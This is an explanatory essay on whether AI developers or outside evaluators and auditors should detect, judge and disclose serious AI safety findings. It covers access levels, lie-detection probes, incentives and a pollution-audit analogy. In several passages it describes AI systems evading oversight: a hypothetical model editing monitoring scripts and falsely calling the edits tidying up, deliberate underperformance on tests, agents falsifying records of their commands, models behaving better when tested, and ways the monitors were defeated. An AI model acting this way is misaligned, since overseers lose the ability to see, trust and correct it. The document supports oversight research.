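# Who should disclose serious AI safety findings: outside auditors or the developer?

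## What do outside AI evaluators do, and what counts as a serious safety finding?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests on their own systems. They also bring in outside researchers to measure what the models can do and look for safety loopholes the companies have missed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Occasionally a test finds evidence that a model could help cause grave harm. Someone then has to decide how serious the evidence is, who should be told, and when, and the developer and the outside researchers may disagree.

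Early evaluations treated a model as a chatbot and asked it questions, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Evaluators now connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, through software called a harness. They then give it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or finishing a small research project without help. A model that fails under clumsy instructions may succeed under good ones, so evaluators vary the instructions and tools to get the best performance they can, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators should disclose, including the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers need these details to tell whether a low score means a safe model or a weak test.

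### Four roles

Developers do most testing themselves, through a safety team that evaluates models and advises on their release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes a process in which internal teams first assess whether a model has a dangerous capability, then whether the company's mitigations limit the danger. The Forum says third parties complement that work.

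An internal audit function is also part of the company, but its staff check whether the company's controls work, including the safety team's, and report directly to the board of directors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) trace the practice to the 1930s and note that it is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. They suggest that internal auditors at an AI company could examine the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and the company's governance, such as who can override a decision to hold back a release. By design, these auditors have unrestricted access to internal information, but they work for the company, and the board does not have to share their findings with anyone outside it.

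An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations pay for most of its work, and it accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model secretly working against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that investigates model behaviour, including manipulation and agents that go rogue, and builds open tools for doing so. The UK and US governments have their own testing bodies, the UK AI Security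 Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

Evaluators have traditionally worked from their own offices and tested whatever version of a model the developer sent them. Some now place staff inside the developer, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first partners.

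An auditor is an external evaluator who gives a formal opinion on whether a developer's claims or practices meet a stated standard. An evaluator can simply report that a model completed seven of twenty tasks, but an auditor has to judge whether the company passed, which requires criteria written in advance. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used in training, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it. They use "assessment" for either or both, and define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party assessment that draws on deep access to non-public information.

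They also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had materially deceived them. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

### METR and the word "audit"

The distinction between evaluating and auditing matters because a reader who hears that outsiders audited a model will assume they could have failed it and said so. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and people had begun to describe it as an auditor. In May 2024 Beth Barnes, then METR's head of research, published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct that impression. She wrote that nobody should consider METR to have audited either model. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations,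 done under a confidentiality agreement. METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to deploy.

METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. Barnes quoted OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks. In it, OpenAI explained that the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR, had tested early versions of the model and could not fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks). The Center never had the released version, which could take in more text at once and solved problems better, both relevant to the risks under test. OpenAI wrote that the Center would need to fine-tune and test the final version for a reliable judgement.

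If the testers had found something alarming anyway, under those terms they could have told OpenAI, but the public would have learned of it only if OpenAI chose to publish it.

The terms are still used loosely. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors "or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep its pledge without ever asking anyone for an opinion on whether a standard was met. Apollo Research has proposed a role between auditor and evaluator, in which embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, using methods borrowed from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

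### Where findings appear

The system card is the document outsiders see most often. The developer writes it, often including results from third parties. A risk report is longer and makes the developer's case about the dangers its models pose and how it manages them. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

Evaluators also publish reports under their own names. METR's recent *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. An audit report would go further and set out the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Any of these reports can have two versions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a full version for the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

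### What makes a finding serious

A serious safety finding is evidence that an AI system, or the way a company manages it, could contribute to severe, large-scale harm. Gomez and colleagues list the three technical areas of risk that people in the field usually have in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in harmful ways.

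A serious safety finding concerns harm that could still happen, which makes it more useful than a report of an incident but also easier to dispute. In an incident, the harm has already happened, as when autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in 2026. A serious finding also differs from an ordinary bug, which has limited effects and can be fixed by a programmer without anyone outside the company needing to know. Three invented cases show the range of serious findings.

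An evaluator might ask volunteers with a year of university biology to plan the production of a dangerous virus. If those working alone fail, but those helped by an unreleased model write plans that specialists consider workable, the evaluator has found a dangerous capability. This is not a bug, because the developer built the model to answer hard scientific questions well, and many of the same answers would help a vaccine researcher. With no faulty code to correct, the developer has to train the model to refuse, filter the requests or restrict who may use it. The finding is not an incident either, because nobody has made the virus.

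Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write the company's software, including the code that will train the next model. An evaluator reading the logs notices that the model has several times edited a monitoring script so that some of its actions went unrecorded, and has described the edits as tidying up. One careless edit that broke the logging would be a bug, but a repeated pattern with a false description is evidence of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues something its developer did not intend. Any harm would come later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, often long before release. A misaligned model might set itself running without permission inside the company, or try to corrupt its successor.

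Customers could not discover evidence of this kind because they do not have the model. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues judged that external checks largely did not cover the risks of such internal use. That has begun to change. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI that will look for, among other things, models subverting their controls during internal deployment.

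The last case looks most like a bug. A developer claims in its system card that a filter stops nearly every request for help with chemical weapons. An evaluator splits such requests across several innocent-looking messages and gets a usable answer six times in ten. A similar hole in a filter against swearing would be a routine repair. This one is serious because it lets through help with chemical weapons, and because people have relied on the developer's claim, starting with whoever approved the release. It becomes an incident if someone uses the hole to hurt people.

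Some findings do not fit these patterns. When METR assessed the pace of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, nothing had malfunctioned and nobody had come to harm. Yet NPR reported that the assessment raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. People have to judge how serious a finding is, and they can disagree.

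### From detection to publication

Handling a flaw like the hole the evaluator found in the chemical-weapons filter can be divided into five steps: detecting it, judging its severity, reporting it privately, fixing it and publishing the finding.

Outside testers' ability to detect safety flaws depends on the access developers give them. The tester found this flaw because the developer supplied the model with its filter switched on and let the tester send hundreds of forbidden requests without closing the account.

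Judging the severity requires more than the failure rate. It also depends on how much the answers would help someone who meant harm, whether a second system would have spotted the suspicious account and shut it down, and whether anyone has already tried the trick. The developer has the usage records that bear on the last two questions, while a specialist in chemical weapons, perhaps at a government institute, is better able to answer the first. The tester may have neither the records nor the expertise.

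The private report usually goes to the developer, though a board committee or a government body could receive it too. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it unduly influence the conclusions.

Only the developer can retrain the filter or withdraw the model. An outsider can only recommend a repair and, if the developer permits it, test again. Repairs take time, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period for fixing findings before publication. OpenAI says that testing by the British and American government bodies, some of it on safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements in its systems.

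Either the developer or the evaluator may publish the findings, both may publish them in different words, or neither may publish them. Before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote private reports, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in public. METR then wrote its own public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval.

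If the developer's own safety team had found the hole, the developer would have handled all five steps. When an outsider takes part, different parties can handle different steps, and the contract largely determines who does what. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot due to start at OpenAI in December 2026, which is useful to compare with the early GPT-4 tests.

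| Step | GPT-4 tests | Transluce pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The Alignment Research Center, on early versions of the model | Transluce, on the models and records that OpenAI agrees to show it |
| Judgement of severity | OpenAI, with no formal expectation that the tests would affect deployment | Transluce in its own report; OpenAI for its own decisions |
| Private report | To OpenAI alone | To OpenAI before release; in full to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
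| Remedy | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Publication | OpenAI, in its system card | Transluce, subject to redactions that OpenAI may request, and on released models only |

The question of who should disclose therefore has several parts, and a good answer for one step may not suit the next. Under the pilot's terms, Transluce has editorial control over its report. But if its staff find something serious in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the board committee will receive the full finding, and Transluce may not publish it.

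## Who is better able to detect and judge a grave problem?

A developer starts with far more evidence about its models than anyone else. It has the training data, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the logs of how staff and customers have used the model, and the people who built it. Apollo Research argues for outside scrutiny but accepts that developers have substantially more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than a third party could feasibly acquire.

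Developers have still missed serious problems in their own systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects several recent cases. Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which it did not notice at first, in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' live systems. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from cybersecurity tests that were not covered by the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic.

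In March 2026, an outside tester from METR found flaws of this sort before they had caused an incident. The tester spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. The monitors also missed helper agents started by other agents, and simple jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) fooled them even after a warning about the attack. METR said the first flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's staff had not found these flaws, and METR could find them only because Anthropic had given it access.

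Part of the advantage probably came from METR's task, which was to defeat the monitor. People who build a monitor tend to test it against the failures they already had in mind. Outsiders can also compare companies. METR's work with several developers showed that some track their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others, which no developer could have learned from its own records. Apollo Research adds that detecting scheming is not central to building a product, so a specialist group can pool the expertise and spread it across developers, provided that such reviews become normal practice rather than a favour from one cooperative company.

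Outside evaluators did not build the model and do not decide when to release it, so a bad result does not count against their own earlier work. The Frontier Model Forum considers third parties particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that researchers and users with no special access may notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

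### What each kind of access allows

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by their level of access to an AI system. Investigators with black-box access see only the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Grey-box access adds records of the system in use, such as logs, standing instructions and traces of an agent's actions. White-box access covers the model's training data, settings and weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training that determine its behaviour. The developer typically has white-box access to its own model, while a regulator called in after an incident typically has black-box access.

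An evaluator who can only send queries can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. If the model writes working code for a new cyberattack, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the evaluator may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have held back. The evaluator also cannot easily tell whether customers are using the same model with the same filters.

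Access to raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem, helps to separate these explanations. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that letting monitors read the reasoning raised the share of bad behaviour they caught from 52% to 80% on average. However, the reasoning is not always reliable. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately underperform on tests in ways that escaped even monitors built to catch this. Anthropic reported that a technical error had caused it to base rewards partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained that way may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards, whatever is driving its behaviour. An evaluator who had only the transcripts could not know about the error.

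Evaluators can check what a model writes by examining its activations, the numbers its layers pass along as it produces an answer, for patterns associated with lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which mattered more.

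Training records allow an evaluator to investigate why a model behaves as it does. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: (1) training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls, (2) strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so, (3) it never tried to during internal deployment, and (4) monitors would detect any reasoning about subversion. An outsider with only the finished model can properly investigate only the second claim and part of the fourth, because the first requires the training records and the third requires the company's logs.

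Interviews help evaluators interpret all this material. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they had to ask staff how the company had assembled the data, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to learn who produces a company's documents and what incentives the writers faced, because this helps auditors judge how far to trust the documents. Staff may also tell an evaluator about a worry they have not raised with management. But evaluators still need to check what staff tell them against the records.

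### How much access does an audit need?

Companies resist giving deep access because it can expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues tested whether more data or computing power could substitute for this access. A small neural network called a probe represented the auditor. They varied how much of the target model the probe could access, how many queries it could learn from, and how large it was (a proxy for computing power).

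For each combination of resources, *r* = (access, data, compute), the researchers trained probes of several designs and recorded the best score, *P(r)*. A level curve joins combinations with equal scores, like a contour line on a map. If little access with a lot of data and more access with less data lie on the same curve, an auditor could accept one in place of the other. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't raise the score. *P(r)* is a lower bound because a better auditing method might score higher with the same resources.

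They tried three tasks. In the first, which used 1,650 small models trained for the purpose, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

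In the second task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The score measures how well a probe separates honest answers from false ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. The score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the raw number behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. A developer can easily swap one answer for another but would find it harder to fake all the calculations behind it.

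The third task is the closest to a serious safety finding. It tested how well probes could detect lying by four large language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 example conversations but no access to internal layers, the probes scored 0.90. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000.

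These results suggest that an auditor looking for lies needs some access to a model's internals, but not necessarily full access. However, the probes scored high only on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which the model followed an instruction to deceive. On other kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most training data. When models lied by changing their answer under pressure, some probes did no better than chance. Extra training data often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of the first kind.

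An evaluator investigating a new model may well be looking for a form of deception of which nobody has labelled examples, so a good score on familiar lies is weak reassurance. The experiments also did not test training records, company logs or interviews, so they cannot show how much an embedded evaluator gains from these sources. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify the access, data and computing power needed for each question, rather than one level of access for everything.

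### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, each of which combines a depth of access, a length of time and a set of methods.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, its reasoning text, and some documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
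| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
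| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | The company has kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

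Most of the example conclusions are reassuring, and reassuring conclusions require the higher levels. Establishing that something is wrong usually takes much less. METR needed three weeks and one person to show that an agent's traffic could get past Anthropic's monitors, but it would have needed far longer to show that no such gaps remained. An evaluator's lack of full access is therefore not a reason to dismiss an alarming finding from a short assessment, although full access might change the judgement of how serious it is.

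A finding can also be accurate but mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor may test the public model thoroughly while the company runs a riskier one internally, or the company may change a filter a week after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent with many tools. Or the public product may be secure while thieves can steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards. Level 1 rules out only some of these errors, so its conclusions apply to the system tested and reveal little about the company as a whole.

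### Why testing the finished model may be too late

Until recently, external evaluators often received the final checkpoint shortly before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that testing at this stage was inadequate for managing AI risk. An AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, whereas products such as cars and toys mainly endanger the customer, so testing before sale suits them.

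Apollo Research argued in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented the attack because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also expects the gap between what companies have and what the public sees to grow. Developers can keep new models from competitors and use them to automate research, which is among their scarcest resources. The most advanced systems may therefore exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies.

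The risk also depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model. The same model might be fairly safe in a company whose monitors cover every internal use and whose staff act quickly on warnings, but dangerous in a company without either safeguard. An evaluator who receives only a copy of the model learns nothing about these procedures.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless throughout an evaluation and act differently afterwards, so evaluators need access to its internals.

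Apollo's remedy is to embed evaluators with the same access as employees, though its own team of six at OpenAI will work under narrower, agreed rules. The argument is strong for internal use and company procedures, which an outsider has no other way to inspect. Evaluation awareness is harder to fix, because it spoils the developer's own tests too and would also affect any extra tests an embedded evaluator ran. Embedding helps with this mainly by letting evaluators read logs of real work, in which the model had less reason to suspect a test, and examine activations, which may be harder for it to disguise. Even the logs may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model. The final checkpoint is still worth testing for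 dangers that begin with release, such as help for customers who want to make a weapon.

### Why outsiders can get it wrong

The Frontier Model Forum does not think outside assessments can replace a company's internal safety processes, because internal teams know their systems and how they developed them. Staff may know that an alarming log entry came from a deliberate exercise, or that a second safeguard would have stopped the action. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that external audit firms have limited knowledge of a company's technology and safety culture, so they struggle to tell whether a control works in practice or only on paper.

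Leading evaluators, including the US government's testing centre, also lack the time and model access for rigorous tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much limits on time and access can matter to outside investigators. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days, up from a planned two, on seven questions agreed beforehand. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. They could not query the main model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed,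 those agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their own commands and results.

Outsiders also often have to accept the developer's word, as auditors do at the first assurance level. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. If those answers had been wrong, METR might have reached a false conclusion despite careful reasoning.

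These are good reasons to doubt a quick verdict from outside, but not all of them favour leaving the judgement to the developer. OpenAI could have given the investigators more time and let them query the model, and the falsified records would have misled its own staff too. Even with better access, an outside evaluator would have less background knowledge than the developer, but it can narrow that gap by showing a draft to people who know the system and asking them to point out any misunderstandings.

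### Could internal auditors judge instead?

An internal audit function seems to combine the developer's knowledge with some of an outsider's independence. Gomez and colleagues say this would require auditors who report to the board, work separately from the product and safety teams, and have no pay or promotion that depends on a release. The auditors would stay long enough to learn how safety procedures work in practice and to see whether promised fixes are made. Because they would already work within the company's security systems, the company would not have to send its most sensitive material elsewhere.

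Outside auditors could also respond fairly quickly. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so annual audits would soon be out of date, but a rapid review of a new concern could give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That would be useful if, for example, a safety team had dismissed a worrying pattern in the logs and the board wanted a second opinion before a release.

Staffing such a team would be difficult. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and those who do may come from the company's own technical teams. Someone who helped design a monitor last year should not judge it now, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before staff audit their former work. The auditors also need to look beyond policies and committees. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, but it left known vulnerabilities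 unpatched and attackers exploited them.

Even a well-run internal audit is independent only of the teams it examines, not of the company. Outsiders may see its work as "marking one's own homework", especially if they cannot read it. The case for internal audit at AI developers rests largely on experience in banking and other industries, so it is unknown how well internal auditors would handle a finding about a misaligned model.

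Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company directs the work and brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. The executive could keep the most sensitive evidence in-house and give the specialists verified answers. This protects secrets, but the specialists would have to rely on the company's account where a grave problem might be hardest to see.

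A board could use internal auditors to challenge the company's safety team and still give external evaluators direct access to the evidence. These groups may then disagree about how serious a finding is, as they easily could over Anthropic's evidence on AI-assisted research. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. It also asks companies to encourage these organisations to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees.

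## Who has more reason to report bad news?

When a developer finds a serious problem in its own model, publishing the finding can be expensive. Retraining the model or adding filters may delay a release and let a competitor release first. The news may also scare investors. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in development in September 2026, after a series of hacking incidents, and that world markets dipped the following Monday. Anthropic, which has since gone public, was then preparing to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, a one percent fall in its share price would cost shareholders $20 billion.

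A published finding can also become evidence in court. If someone later uses the model to hurt people, the victims' lawyers can use a dated report to show what the company knew before the release. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer that staff never write the finding down, which is worse than not publishing it, because managers may then not act on it.

Developers also have reasons to report bad news. Customers who buy a model for sensitive work need to trust what the developer says about it, and OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives trust as one reason for inviting outsiders to test its models. The law sometimes requires disclosure. A developer may also expect the news to come out anyway, since employees leave and talk, and an attack on another company leaves traces on that company's machines. A developer caught hiding a problem has to explain why it hid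 the problem as well as the problem itself. The fear of being caught is weakest for a model that only the developer uses.

A developer can benefit from reporting some kinds of bad news. A finding that its model can break into well-defended networks is frightening, but it also advertises the model's abilities. Talk of danger may also lead to rules that suit the leading companies. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought that Anthropic's chief executive was sincere in proposing new regulation and that the proposals would help the company in the long run. A developer gets no such benefit from reporting that a filter fails or that staff left a model unmonitored. A developer that readily publishes findings about alarming capabilities may therefore still hide failures of its own controls.

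Developers do sometimes publish such failures. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that OpenAI offered a framework for reporting incidents publicly in September 2026, after identifying six new ones. The framework is voluntary, and Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, told Curi that openness based only on the companies' goodwill was not enough.

### What evaluators stand to lose and gain

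An external evaluator loses no sales when a release is delayed, but it may need the developer's help, above all access, to do its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November fell short of that pledge, and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let the evaluators in. An evaluator in this position can feel pressure without being threatened, because its staff know that the company decides whether to invite them back.

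Money, computing credits and job prospects create similar pressure. METR has to hire people who could work for AI companies instead, and Barnes described the pay at those companies as "skyrocketing" in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. A researcher who expects to apply to one of those companies soon may not want to embarrass it.

Evaluators can also gain from alarming results, which attract journalists, donors and officials. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its funders, opens with its findings on dangerous behaviour by AI agents and lists a *New York Times* profile among its media highlights. Most charities publicise their work like this, and it isn't evidence that METR exaggerates. An evaluator that kept raising false alarms would eventually lose its reputation, but this could take years if nobody else had the access needed to repeat its tests.

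The two temptations do not necessarily cancel out. An evaluator could overstate the danger of AI in general, which brings attention, while going easy on the company that gives it access.

But dependence has not always kept evaluators quiet. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on. Anthropic still let METR assess its AI research that autumn. This shows that a harsh review need not end the relationship, though other companies might respond differently.

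### What can the public infer from silence?

Whether a problem becomes public depends on both detection and publication. Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious problem. The developer detects 90% of these problems and publishes half of what it detects. An outside evaluator detects only 60% but publishes everything it finds.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 200 have a problem. The developer detects 180 of the problems and publishes 90, so 110 go unreported. The other 800 models have no problem and no report. If the developer reports nothing about a model, the chance that it has a problem is therefore 110 out of 910, or about 12%. The evaluator publishes 120 problems and misses 80, so if it reports nothing, the chance is 80 out of 880, or about 9%.

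| Who has reported nothing | Models with an unreported problem | All models without a report | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 110 | 910 | 12% |
| Evaluator | 80 | 880 | 9% |
| Both, acting independently | 44 | 844 | 5% |
| Evaluator, with half its findings blocked | 140 | 940 | 15% |

In general, if *p* is the share of models with a problem and *r* is the share of problems that a party both detects and publishes, the chance that a model has a problem when that party has reported none is *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *pr*). For a given *p*, this chance depends only on *r*, so a party that detects less can still be the better source if it publishes more of what it detects. The developer's silence would become more reassuring than the evaluator's if the developer published more than two thirds of what it detected, or if it blocked more than a quarter of the evaluator's findings.

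These figures assume that nobody reports a problem that does not exist. Suppose the evaluator, perhaps eager for attention, raises a false alarm about one in ten sound models. When it reports nothing, the chance of a problem is now 10%, hardly more than before. But its reports are much less reliable, because 80 of its 200 alarms are false.

The example also makes a more important assumption, that the two parties act independently. Suppose instead that the developer stays silent about half the problems and blocks the evaluator from reporting them. For the rest, both publish whatever they detect. If neither reports anything, the chance of a problem is 11.5%, almost the same as without an evaluator. If the same number of findings had been blocked at random, the chance would be about 9%. An evaluator therefore adds most when it can publish findings that the developer would rather withhold.

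Readers also need to know that the evaluator looked for problems. If the developer never gave the evaluator access, readers learn nothing from its silence, and the chance remains 20%. The example treats all problems as equally serious, so the 12% understates the danger to the public when a developer publishes its mild findings and hides its worst.

Nobody knows how often bad news is hidden at AI companies, but another industry has measured how often paid auditors hide it and what happens when their incentives change.

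### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat has required the more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Audit firms could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

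*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator tested a different system. About half of the 473 plants, all around Ahmedabad and Surat, kept the old arrangement. For the other half, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

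Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

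The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting firms that were already more honest. The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

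Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test it separately. Some auditors still cheated under the new system. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39% fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over time the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors.

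### How far does the comparison hold?

The comparison with AI is useful because the Gujarat auditors were also outsiders and formally independent. They sent their reports directly to a regulator, but misled it because the plants could hire other auditors.

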